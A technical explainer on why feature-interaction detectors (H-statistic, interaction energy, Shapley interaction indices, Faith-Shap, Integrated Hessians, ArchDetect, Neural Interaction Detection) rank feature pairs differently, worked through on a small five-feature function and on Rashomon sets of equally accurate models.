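# Why feature-interaction detectors disagree, and why equally accurate models contain different interactions

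## What a feature interaction is, and two ways that findings about it can differ

A predictive model takes measured quantities, called features, and returns a number, such as a house price, a risk of default, or an expected count of insurance claims. Two features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. For example, a car's age and brand interact in a model of claim rates if being new raises the predicted rate far more for one brand than for others. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees contain many interactions that are hard to see. Statisticians and computer scientists have therefore developed interaction detectors, which score how strongly the features in each pair or group interact.

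Two detectors often rank the same feature pairs differently on the same model, and a single detector can rank them differently on two models that predict almost equally well. These disagreements have different causes, so an analyst who mistakes one for the other will try the wrong remedy.

### Additive and non-additive predictions

A small table is enough to show an interaction. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) take a model with two features, x₁ with three possible values and x₂ with two. They list its six predictions before and after changing one of them.

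| x₁ | Additive: x₂ = 0 | Additive: x₂ = 1 | Effect of raising x₂ | One cell changed: x₂ = 0 | One cell changed: x₂ = 1 | Effect of raising x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | +20 | 90 | 110 | +20 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | +20 | 70 | **130** | +60 |

In the additive version, every prediction is the sum of a constant of 100, an amount that depends on x₁ alone (0, −10 or −30) and an amount that depends on x₂ alone (0 or 20). The amounts need not follow a straight line, and those for x₁ do not. If the last cell changes from 90 to 130, raising x₂ adds 20 in two rows and 60 in the third, so no choice of constant and one-feature amounts reproduces all six numbers.

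Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give the general form. A model f has no interaction between x₁ and x₂ if

f(x) = g(all features except x₁) + h(all features except x₂).

The functions g and h can be arbitrarily complicated; the condition rules out only terms that depend jointly on x₁ and x₂. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states the condition for groups of any size. The features in a group interact when the output cannot be written as a sum of functions that each omit one of them. So x₁x₂x₃ is a three-way interaction, while x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ contains two pairwise interactions and no three-way one, because each term omits a feature.

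Whether a model is additive also depends on the scale of its output. Suppose a model multiplies a base claim rate by 1.5 for young drivers and by 2 for old cars. The two features interact when the output is claims per year, but not when it is the logarithm of that rate, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Gao and Sun use the log rate on insurance data because the tariff is additive on that scale.

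### Main effects and their reference points

The main effect of a feature is the part of the output that depends on that feature alone. In the additive table, the main effect of x₂ is 20. In the changed table, it could be 20, 60, or something in between, so an analyst needs a convention for choosing a value, and two are common.

One convention is to average over the other features. The partial dependence of a model on a feature is the average prediction when that feature is fixed at a chosen value and all the others keep their distribution in the data. To estimate it from N rows, one sets the feature to that value in every row, computes the model's prediction for each row, and averages the N predictions. Fixing two features at once gives a partial dependence surface for the pair. Partial dependence can change with the data even when the model stays the same. If the three values of x₁ are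 equally common, the partial dependence on x₂ in the changed table rises from 86.7 to 120, a main effect of 33.3. If eight rows in ten have x₁ = 3 and the other two values share the rest, the main effect is 52.

The other convention compares the input with a baseline, a reference input whose values represent "feature absent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: a vector of zeros, the population mean, rows drawn from the training data, or an input constructed for the task, such as a blurred copy of an image. The choice of baseline can determine whether a prediction shows any interaction. In the changed table, the prediction for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 is 120. With x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 as the baseline, the prediction starts at 90, and changing x₁ alone adds 10 while changing x₂ alone adds 20. The total is 120, so the interaction is zero. With x₁ = 3, x₂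 = 0 as the baseline, the prediction starts at 70 and the two changes add 30 and 60. The total is 160, so the interaction is −40.

Whether the table as a whole is additive does not depend on any of this, but the size of the departure from additivity and the inputs where it appears do. When a model has other features to average over, even the existence of an interaction can depend on the definition. Gao and Sun define the interaction of a pair on its partial dependence surface. A term x₁x₂x₃ in which x₃ averages to zero then vanishes from the surface of x₁ and x₂, so the pair counts as not interacting, although it does interact under Friedman and Popescu's condition on the full model.

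### The fitted model and the process behind the data

All of these definitions apply to a function, and an analyst might have either of two functions in mind. The fitted model is the function that training produced, and anyone with access can query it at any input. The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produced the data, and nobody can query it outside simulations. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, calls them two levels of ground truth and runs every synthetic experiment at both, first treating the true function as the model and then training models on noisy samples from it. An error at the first level can come only from the detector, while an error at the second can also come from the model's own mistakes.

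A model may miss interactions that exist in the world, or contain ones that don't. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial spurious interactions when its features are strongly correlated. Gao and Sun point out that training also fits the noise in the sample, so almost every pair of features shows at least a faint interaction in the trained model, including pairs that have none in the data. A detector that reports such an interaction describes the model correctly, but it is a mistake to read the report as a fact about customers or patients.

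### What a detector returns, and who wants it

Most detectors return one score per pair of features. With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 features give 45 scores and 50 features give 1,225. The user sorts the scores and reads from the top. The H-statistic, the Shapley interaction indices, Hessian-based scores and Neural Interaction Detection are all used this way, though some score the whole model and others score one prediction at a time and leave the averaging to the user. Almost no score is exactly zero, so the finding is mostly the ranking. The list usually comes without a cutoff, and many users keep only the top few pairs.

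Auditors want such lists to see how a model uses sensitive information. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) examines how much COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, might rely on race and sex. Its measure concerns features rather than interactions, but interactions raise the same worry. A model could weigh prior arrests differently for different groups, and a summary of each feature by itself might average out the difference.

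Insurers and lenders often have a more practical aim. They train a flexible model, look for its strongest interactions, and add those as terms to a simpler additive model that people can read. As *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) explains, someone who leaves interactions out and sees only the one-feature partial dependence curves loses the share of the model's variance that is not additive. This equality is exact when the features are independent. For the changed table above, with all six cells equally common, that share is about 23%.

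Scientists use the rankings to form hypotheses. For example, *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026) covers a database of designs for stellarators, a type of magnetic fusion device. It applies pairwise scores to a model of the database to look for design features that matter jointly.

These users need different things from the same number. The auditor cares about the interactions in the fitted model, including spurious ones, because that model makes the decisions. The physicist uses the model only to learn about the process behind the data. The insurer, whose needs fall somewhere between these two, wants feature pairs that will still improve predictions on next year's policies.

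### Changing the detector and changing the model

Suppose one team reports that age and income form the strongest interaction in a credit dataset, and another team reports income and debt. The teams trained different models and ran different detectors, so readers can't tell from the two reports whether the models, the detectors, or both caused the disagreement.

Detector disagreement is a difference between the findings of two detectors applied to the same model. If both detectors compute their scores exactly, they can rank interactions differently only because they define interaction strength differently, and collecting more data will not remove the difference. The usual name for this situation, "the disagreement problem", comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022), which used it for scores of single features. *GRANITE* (2026) limits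 the term to explanations of the same kind, so a score for one prediction does not "disagree" with a score for the whole model. It traces the remaining disagreement to differences in how methods fill in absent features and how they treat interactions.

Model disagreement appears when one detector gives different results for two models that predict about equally well. The definition of strength is the same but the models' functions differ, so both scores can be correct, each for its own model. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) cautions that its own method's results describe one fitted model and might differ for another. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, calls the two comparisons "orthogonal questions", again with single-feature scores in mind, but the description fits interactions too. The credit teams could find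 the source of their disagreement by running both detectors on both models. Differences between detectors on the same model come from the definitions, and differences between models under the same detector come from the models.

### Models that count as equally good

Model disagreement needs a definition of "about as well". The standard one is the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event, a comparison that statisticians were already making in 2001. In the form that Fisher and colleagues use, it is

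R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f₀)] + ε }.

F is a class of models that the analyst chooses in advance, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and E denotes its average over the population. The reference model f₀ may be the best model known or the one already in use. A model in F belongs to the set if its average loss exceeds that of f₀ by no more than ε.

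ε is the extra error that the analyst agrees to overlook. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) admits every model whose mean squared error is within 15% of the best. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the best error was 0.200, so ε was 0.03 and any model with an error up to 0.230 counted as equally good. The 15% is not derived from the data. A larger ε never removes models from the set, so the range of interaction scores within it either stays the same or widens. That range also depends on the class F. If F contains only additive models, no model in the set has any interaction, whatever the value of ε.

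Two models with the same average loss may give the same applicant quite different predictions, so Thackshanaramana B compares only models that agree on every row of the dataset.

The population average also can't be computed in practice, and papers replace it in different ways. Fisher and colleagues use the loss on the sample at hand, while *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses the loss on validation data kept out of training. Nobody can list the whole set of good models for neural networks, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) works with the good models that its own training runs reached. Finding one good model with different interactions proves that the set contains disagreement, but finding none in the pool may only mean that training kept reaching similar models.

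### Error in the scores themselves

A third source of difference is estimation error, which arises when a detector computes its score from too few samples. It can make findings differ even when the definition and the model are the same. Molnar's textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* explains that people accept this error because computing the H-statistic for one pair can take 2n² predictions on n rows, or 200 million for a dataset of 10,000 rows. Most users therefore draw a subset of rows. A different subset gives a different score, so pairs with similar strengths can change order in the ranking.

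This is error in the ordinary sense, since there is a right answer and the computed value differs from it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests of explanations, between disagreement about what to measure and mistakes in measuring an agreed quantity. Taking more samples reduces the mistakes but does not resolve the disagreement.

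Model disagreement is easy to confuse with estimation error because training and scoring can each have a random seed, the number that starts a program's random draws. Whang and Stoyanovich (2026) vary the two seeds separately in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a study of a widely used family of single-feature scores. A new training seed produces a new model, so any change in the scores may be model disagreement. When the model stays the same and only the scoring seed changes, any change in the ranking is estimation error. An analyst can measure that error with a few reruns before attributing a difference to the detector or the model.

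## What each detector computes, shown on one function

Detectors can disagree even when each computes its score without error. The easiest way to see why is to run them all on a function small enough to work out by hand. Take

f(x) = 0.4·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅ + 2·x₃,

where each of the five features is 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. All 32 possible inputs are then equally common. Some detectors score a single prediction and need a baseline. For those, the prediction to explain is the one at all ones, f = 3.4, and the baseline is all zeros, where f = 0. The function stands in for a trained model. Nothing here is estimated from a sample, so any disagreement comes from the definitions.

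This example compares pair A (x₁, x₂) with pair B (x₃, x₄). Pair A appears in its own two-feature product, which has a coefficient of 0.4. Pair B appears only inside a three-feature product, which has a coefficient of 1, and x₃ also has a large separate term.

Most of the scores are built from one quantity, a difference of differences. Hold the other features at some values, called the context, and compare the effect of raising one feature of the pair when the other is 1 and when it is 0:

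δ = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0),

where the arguments are the values of the two features in the pair. If their effects simply add up, δ is zero. For pair A, δ is 0.4 in every context. For pair B it depends on x₅. With x₁ and x₂ at 0, δ is 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1 when x₅ = 1, and 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0 when x₅ = 0.

A score that averages δ over contexts is therefore 0.4 for pair A. For pair B, it equals the total weight on contexts with x₅ = 1, so pair B ranks first if that weight is above 0.4. Much of the disagreement below arises because this weight differs between detectors.

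### Interaction energy and H²

Interaction energy and H² both start from the partial dependence surface of the pair. To get the energy, Gao and Sun first tabulate this surface on a grid of values. They then reduce each cell by its row average and its column average, and increase it by the average of the whole table:

r(a,b) = F(a,b) − F̄(a,·) − F̄(·,b) + F̄(·,·).

This removes the main effects and leaves a table of residuals. The energy is the average squared residual, with each cell weighted by how common its values are. For the two pairs the tables are:

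| Values of the pair | A: average prediction | A: residual | B: average prediction | B: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.125 | +0.100 | 0.100 | +0.125 |
| 0, 1 | 1.125 | −0.100 | 0.100 | −0.125 |
| 1, 0 | 1.125 | −0.100 | 2.100 | −0.125 |
| 1, 1 | 1.525 | +0.100 | 2.600 | +0.125 |

Pair B's δ averages 0.5 because x₅ is 1 in half of the data, while pair A's δ is 0.4. Each residual is a quarter of its pair's δ, so the energy is 0.1² = 0.0100 for pair A and 0.125² = 0.0156 for pair B. Pair B therefore ranks first.

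H² divides this energy by the variation of the whole surface. The formula in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* sums over the N rows of the data:

H² = Σᵢ [F₁₂(xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂) − F₁(xᵢ₁) − F₂(xᵢ₂)]² / Σᵢ F₁₂(xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂)².

Here F₁₂ is the partial dependence on the pair, F₁ and F₂ are the partial dependences on its two features, and all three are shifted to have a mean of zero. The denominator includes the main effects as well as the interaction. For pair A, each feature moves the surface by 0.1 either side of its mean, which adds 0.01 per feature to the denominator, so H² = 0.01/0.03 = 0.333. For pair B, x₃ moves the surface by 1.125 either side and x₄ by 0.125, so the denominator is 1.297 and H² = 0.0156/1.297 = 0.012.

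Pair A's H² is now almost 28 times pair B's because of the term 2·x₃, which is not part of the interaction between x₃ and x₄. Without that term, both pairs would have the same H², 0.333.

Friedman and Popescu knew that H² need not reflect how much an interaction matters to the whole model. For users who want only the influential interactions, they suggest in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* dividing by the variation of the full model's predictions instead. That variation is 1.389 here, which gives 0.007 for pair A and 0.011 for pair B. Because the divisor is the same for every pair, this version always ranks pairs in the same order as the energy does.

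### The Möbius coefficient

The next group of scores comes from cooperative game theory, where players form groups and each group earns a payoff. The features are the players. The payoff v(S) of a group S is the model's output when the features in S take their values from the input and all the others stay at the baseline. The Möbius coefficient of a group is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subgroups T of S, including the empty one and S itself.

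For a pair, this is δ with every other feature at the baseline. Pair A gets 0.4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.4. Pair B gets 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0, because x₅ is at zero and makes the product zero. For the group of x₃, x₄ and x₅, we take the payoff of 3, subtract the three pair payoffs (2, 2 and 0) and add the three single payoffs (2, 0 and 0), which gives 1.

Only three of the 32 coefficients are non-zero: 2 for x₃ alone, 0.4 for pair A and 1 for the triple. These are the coefficients in the formula for f, and they sum to 3.4. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes the coefficient as the pure contribution of a group, the part that none of its subgroups can account for. The number of coefficients doubles with each added feature, which the paper notes as a drawback.

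Features x₃ and x₄ interact in f, because no sum of one function without x₃ and another without x₄ can reproduce x₃x₄x₅. The Möbius coefficient for pair B is still zero because the Möbius decomposition assigns all of that joint effect to the triple.

The coefficient also depends on how the payoff treats absent features. Fumagalli and colleagues compare setting them to a baseline with averaging over their values in the data. With averaging, a pair's Möbius coefficient when every feature equals 1 is the last residual in the table above, 0.100 for pair A and 0.125 for pair B, so pair B now ranks above pair A. The coefficient is then the pair's term in the functional ANOVA, a standard decomposition of a function into a constant, one-feature effects, pair effects and so on. Interaction energy is the mean square of that term over the data. The energy and the baseline Möbius coefficient are therefore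 more alike in kind than their formulas suggest, though the energy averages over x₅ and the baseline coefficient sets it to zero.

### How the Shapley indices share a three-feature term

A list of scores for single features and pairs has no entry for the term x₃x₄x₅. The Shapley interaction indices must assign that term's value of 1 to other entries, and they differ in which entries receive it.

All of them extend the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among individual players. For every order in which the players can be added one at a time, it credits each player with the change in payoff when that player joins, then averages each player's credit over all orders. The product x₃x₄x₅ changes the payoff only when the last of its three features is added. Each feature is equally likely to be last, so each receives 1/3.

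Grabisch and Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index in 1999. With p features, the score of a pair is

Σ |T|!·(p − |T| − 2)!/(p − 1)! · δ(T), summed over all groups T that contain neither feature of the pair,

where δ(T) is the difference of differences when the features in T are present. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain where these weights come from. Fuse the pair into a single player, put the players in a random order, and compute δ with only the features that come before the fused player present. Feature x₅ comes before it half the time, so pair B scores 0.5. Pair A scores 0.4, as it does in any average of δ.

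The index also equals the Shapley value of x₃ when x₄ is always present minus its Shapley value when x₄ is always absent. With x₄ present, the Shapley value of x₃ is 2.5, which is 2 from its own term plus 0.5 from its half of the x₃x₅ term. With x₄ absent, it is 2, so the index is 0.5.

The pairs (x₃, x₅) and (x₄, x₅) score 0.5 too, so a term worth 1 adds 1.5 to the list. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this inflation and designed the Shapley-Taylor index to avoid it. At order 2, where the list stops at pairs, its score for a pair is

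(2/p) · Σ δ(T)/C(p − 1, |T|), over the same groups T,

with C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k items from n. The random order now keeps the two features separate, and δ uses only the features that come before both of them. Feature x₅ comes before both x₃ and x₄ in a third of the orders. Pair B therefore scores 0.333 and falls behind pair A.

Each single feature's score is its effect at the baseline, which is 2 for x₃ and 0 for the rest. The scores add up to 2 + 0.4 + 3 × 0.333 = 3.4, the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

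Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, keep efficiency but choose the scores by regression. They look for the single and pair scores E whose sums come closest to the payoff of every group at once:

minimise Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ E(T)]², where the inner sum runs over the subgroups T of S with at most two features.

The weight μ(S) is proportional to (p − 1)/[C(p, |S|)·|S|·(p − |S|)], and the fit must be exact for the empty group and the full group. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, give a formula for the solution that doesn't require running the regression: the Möbius coefficient plus a correction for terms too large for the list. For a pair at order 2, each larger group of size m that contains the pair adds 6/(m(m + 1)) times its own Möbius coefficient to the correction. Pair B therefore scores 0 + 6/12 = 0.5.

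Faith-Shap also assigns a total of 1.5 to the three pairs. It restores the total by subtracting 1/6 from the score of each feature in the product, which leaves x₄ with −0.167 even though raising x₄ never lowers f. Dhamdhere and colleagues similarly criticize the Shapley interaction index because main effects can have the wrong sign if they are defined as what remains of the Shapley values after removing the interactions. Here that calculation also gives x₄ a main effect of −0.167.

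The negative score, however, helps Faith-Shap fit the payoffs more closely than Shapley-Taylor does. The true payoff of the product is 0 for any one or two of its features and 1 for all three. Faith-Shap's scores add up to −1/6 for one feature, 1/6 for two and 1 for three, so they are wrong by 1/6 on six groups. Shapley-Taylor's scores add up to 0, 1/3 and 1, so they are wrong by 1/3 on three groups. The regression weights these six groups equally, so Faith-Shap's squared error is half that of Shapley-Taylor.

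In a starker example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and friction between each pair reduces the team's output by 0.2. The full team produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0, and a person working alone also produces 0. Shapley-Taylor of order 2 gives zero to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

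On the opposing side, Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote of three features, where the output is 1 when at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, even though the function consists entirely of interactions. A pair's δ is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, and the index weights the two cases equally. Faith-Shap of order 2 also gives zero, for the same reason. Shapley-Taylor puts two thirds of the weight on the first case and returns 1/3. Neither example settles which index is right in general, because the earlier example tests how well an index fits the function over all groups, while this one tests whether the index shows interaction in a function made of it.

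For a product of m features with a coefficient of 1, each pair inside it receives the following share:

| Features in the product | Möbius coefficient | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| m | 0 | 2/(m(m − 1)) | 6/(m(m + 1)) | 1/(m − 1) |

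Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index agree on pair B only because the largest product in f has three features. They give a pair different values when it is part of a product of four or more features.

The order is also a setting. At order 3, which includes the triple, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give 1 to the triple and 0 to pair B. Kim and Lee note that Faith-Shap reproduces the payoffs exactly whenever no term involves more features than the chosen order. The Shapley interaction index does not depend on the order, so it still gives pair B 0.5.

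### Second derivatives, at a point and along a path

For a smooth model, the natural measure of interaction is the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, the rate at which the slope in one feature changes as the other feature changes. The table of these derivatives for all pairs is the Hessian. For pair A the derivative is 0.4 everywhere. For pair B it equals x₅, so it is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A Hessian-based score therefore ranks pair A first at the baseline and pair B first at the input.

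When features only take the values 0 and 1, a derivative also depends on how the model behaves between those values. Replacing 0.4·x₁x₂ with 0.4·x₁²x₂² changes none of the 32 outputs, but it raises pair A's second derivative from 0.4 to 1.6 when every feature equals 1.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, show that a Hessian at the input can miss an interaction altogether. Their network outputs a high value when exactly one of two features is on and a low value otherwise. Turning on one feature therefore raises the output if the other is off and lowers it if the other is on. Yet the output is flat around each of the four possible inputs, so every second derivative there is zero. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), have a related problem. They are piecewise linear, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except where the pieces meet, and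 there it does not exist.

To get around this, Janizek and colleagues follow a path instead of looking at one point. They build on Integrated Gradients, a single-feature score that adds up a feature's slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. That score is itself a function of the input, so they apply the method to it a second time. The result, Integrated Hessians, is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

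with α and β both running from 0 to 1 and the derivative taken at the point x′ + αβ(x − x′). For ReLU networks they first swap each ReLU for SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which needs no retraining.

For pair A, the derivative is constant at 0.4 and the integral of αβ is 1/2 × 1/2, so the score is 0.4/4 = 0.100. For pair B, the derivative is x₅, which equals αβ on the path. The integral of α²β² is 1/3 × 1/3, so the score is 0.111. Pair B scores slightly higher, but pair A would rank first if the coefficient on x₁x₂ were 0.45 instead of 0.4.

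Both numbers look small because the method splits each product across several entries. Its scores for all ordered pairs, including each feature paired with itself, add up to f(x) − f(x′). So 0.4·x₁x₂ splits into four entries of 0.1. Two are for the pair, one in each order, and the other two count as main effects of x₁ and x₂, although f has no term in either feature alone. The product x₃x₄x₅ splits into nine entries of 1/9. Adding both orders gives 0.200 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.222 for each pair among x₃, x₄ and x₅, with the same ranking.

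### ArchDetect

ArchDetect, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, returns to differences between outputs and needs no derivatives. It computes δ in just two contexts, one with all other features at their input values and one with all of them at the baseline. In each context it divides δ by the distances that the two features move, which are 1 here, and squares the result. The score is the average of the two squares:

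ω̄ = ½ · [(δ at the input context)² + (δ at the baseline context)²].

Pair A scores (0.16 + 0.16)/2 = 0.16, and pair B scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Squaring prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling, which happened in the majority vote, but it loses the sign. It also widens the gap between strong and weak pairs, so these scores are not on the same scale as the indices above.

A thorough version would average the squares over every mixture of input and baseline values, but the number of mixtures grows exponentially with the number of features. Tsang and colleagues leave out the mixed contexts, assuming that baseline values do not combine with input values in some special way. In a sentence about a film, for example, a blank in place of one word should not form a new interaction with the remaining words. The shortcut is exact on f, but for a product of four features it would still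 give each pair 0.5, while the thorough average would be 0.25.

The same paper argues that a measure of non-additivity should not also be used as a measure of what a pair contributes. In a negative review, "bad" and "awful" both lower the predicted sentiment, but the second word lowers it by less when the first is present. Their δ is therefore positive, so an index built on δ gives two negative words a positive score. ArchDetect only finds the interactions, and a companion method computes the joint effect of the features against the baseline. For pair B that joint effect is 2, which comes entirely from the term 2·x₃.

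### The scores side by side

| Score | Question it answers | Pair A | Pair B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² | What share of the variation in the pair's average surface is not additive? | 0.333 | 0.012 | A |
| Interaction energy | How large is the non-additive part of that surface? | 0.0100 | 0.0156 | B |
| Möbius coefficient | What does the pair add jointly when every other feature is at the baseline? | 0.4 | 0 | A |
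| Shapley interaction index | What does the pair add jointly, on average, if both features join together at a random point? | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | What is the pair's share if each larger term is split equally among its pairs? | 0.4 | 0.333 | A |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | What is the pair's score in the best approximation by single features and pairs? | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Hessian at the baseline | How does the slope in one feature change with the other, near the baseline? | 0.4 | 0 | A |
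| Hessian at the input | How does it change near the input? | 0.4 | 1 | B |
| Integrated Hessians | How much does it change along the line from baseline to input? | 0.100 | 0.111 | B |
| ArchDetect | How large is the squared joint effect, averaged over the input and baseline contexts? | 0.16 | 0.5 | B |
| Neural Interaction Detection | How strongly do the two features share paths through a network's weights? | none | none | none |

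Pair B comes first in six rows and pair A in four, but this count depends on which detectors are in the table, so it is not a good way to decide which pair interacts more strongly in f. Interaction energy, the Shapley interaction index, Faith-Shap and ArchDetect all give the contexts with x₅ = 1 a weight of one half, so their agreement on this function is close to a single result repeated. The Möbius coefficient and the Hessian at the baseline agree for a similar reason, since both hold x₅ at zero.

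### Neural Interaction Detection

Neural Interaction Detection (NID) has no value in the table because it uses a network's weights, and f has none. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) base the method on how a feedforward network combines its inputs. Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the values from the layer below. Features can interact only if they influence the same hidden unit, because adding their separate effects at the output creates no interaction.

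The score of a pair comes from the first hidden layer:

NID(i, j) = Σₛ zₛ · min(|Wₛᵢ|, |Wₛⱼ|), summed over the units s of that layer.

Wₛᵢ is the weight from feature i to unit s. The minimum makes the score zero when either feature has no connection to the unit, and Tsang and colleagues chose it over five other kinds of average after trying them all on test functions. The factor zₛ measures the unit's influence on the output. It is the sum, over all paths from the unit to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. This sum is an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the unit's value.

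A small network with three ReLU units can reproduce f on all 32 inputs. The units are max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) with an output weight of 0.4, max(0, x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2) with an output weight of 1, and max(0, x₃) with an output weight of 2. Pair A scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and pair B scores 1 × 1 = 1, so pair B ranks first.

Suppose the network gains two more units, both max(0, x₁ + x₂), with output weights of +1 and −1. They cancel on every input, so the network's output does not change. But pair A's NID score rises to 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.4, which ranks it first. Every other score in the table is the same for both networks on these inputs, though the Hessian-based ones also require smoothing the ReLU units first. Of the detectors in the table, only NID can rank the pairs differently for two networks that compute the same function.

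Tsang and colleagues make such waste less likely by penalising large weights during training, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero. They also test a design in which each feature has its own small network, so that a main effect such as 2·x₃ is less likely to pass through shared units and look like an interaction. These measures affect how well the weights reflect the function, but the score is still not a property of the function.

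*Detection of Interacting Variables* states two further limits in applying NID to insurance models.

*Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the scores are not confined to a fixed range from 0 to 1, which makes them hard to compare across networks. It also notes that NID assumes interactions form in the first hidden layer.

The second assumption can fail completely. Suppose each feature has its own unit in the first layer, max(0, xᵢ), and the three original units move to a second layer. The network still reproduces f on all 32 inputs, but every pair scores zero because no first-layer unit receives two features. Ordinary training rarely separates features this cleanly, because it leaves most weights nonzero. Tsang and colleagues consider only the first layer because this keeps the search fast and worked well enough in their experiments.

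## Choices in the definition that reverse a ranking

Defining interaction strength requires deciding whether to divide by the main effects, how to treat terms of three or more features, and which values to give the features outside the pair. It also requires choosing an output scale and deciding whether to examine the function itself or a network's weights. Each of these choices can reverse the ranking of two feature pairs in the same model.

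### Dividing by the main effects

H² divides the interaction energy by the variation of the pair's whole partial dependence surface. To see what this does to a ranking, write the surface as a table and split each cell into four parts:

F(a,b) = μ + α(a) + β(b) + r(a,b).

Here μ is the overall average, α and β are the deviations of the row and column averages from it, and r is the residual. Gao and Sun prove that the parts do not overlap. Every row and column of r averages to zero, so the product of r with anything that depends on the row alone, or on the column alone, also averages to zero. The average of α(a)β(b) is the average of α times the average of β, and both are zero. The mean squared deviation from μ is therefore M + Δ, where M is the energy of the two main effects and Δ is the interaction energy. This gives

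H² = Δ/(M + Δ) = 1/(1 + M/Δ).

H² depends only on the ratio M/Δ, and it falls as that ratio rises. If pair u has more interaction energy than pair v, H² ranks v first exactly when M/Δ is larger for u than for v. In the five-feature function above, the ratio is 2 for pair A (x₁, x₂) and 82 for pair B (x₃, x₄), so H² ranks A first even though B has more interaction energy.

Gao and Sun give an extreme example of this with the model 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄, in which each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The εx₃x₄ term is spurious, and ε shrinks towards zero as the model improves.

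| Pair | Main-effect energy M | Interaction energy Δ | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 100 | 1 | 1/101 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0 | ε² | 1 |

With ε at 0.001, the spurious pair has a millionth of the real pair's energy, yet its H² is 101 times as high. Better training does not help, because multiplying a whole surface by a constant leaves its H² unchanged. The spurious pair keeps the maximum score until ε is exactly zero, when H² becomes 0/0.

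The energy does not have this problem. Suppose every estimated surface is within e of the true one, and the weakest real interaction has a residual table of size d, both measured by root mean square. Removing the main effects cannot increase the error, so a pair without an interaction has an estimated residual of at most e, and an interacting pair has one of at least d − e. If e is below d/2, the energy ranks every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair.

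Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, show in a simulation that main effects change the H-statistic. They draw four features uniformly from −1 to 1. The outcome is the sum of the features, the three pairwise products of x₁, x₂ and x₃, the product of all three, and some noise. They fit a linear model that contains the correct terms and repeat the experiment 30 times. When they cut the coefficient of x₁ from 1 to 0.1, the H-statistic of x₁ and x₂ rises, although the x₁x₂ term stays the same. For the noise-free function, the formula above gives an increase in H² from 0.14 to 0.25 for that pair and no change from 0.14 for x₂ and x₃.

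A score can also depend on main effects without dividing by them. Greenwell's interaction index measures how much the variability of one feature's partial dependence changes across values of the other. Because main effects enter its numerator, the index moved in the opposite direction from the H-statistic when Herbinger and colleagues tested both.

### Terms with three or more features

Fumagalli and colleagues sort scores by how much weight they give to larger terms. A pure effect counts only the pair's own term, its Möbius coefficient. A full effect also counts every larger term that contains the pair, at full weight, so it equals the difference of differences δ with all other features present. A partial effect counts the pair's own term and a fraction of each larger one.

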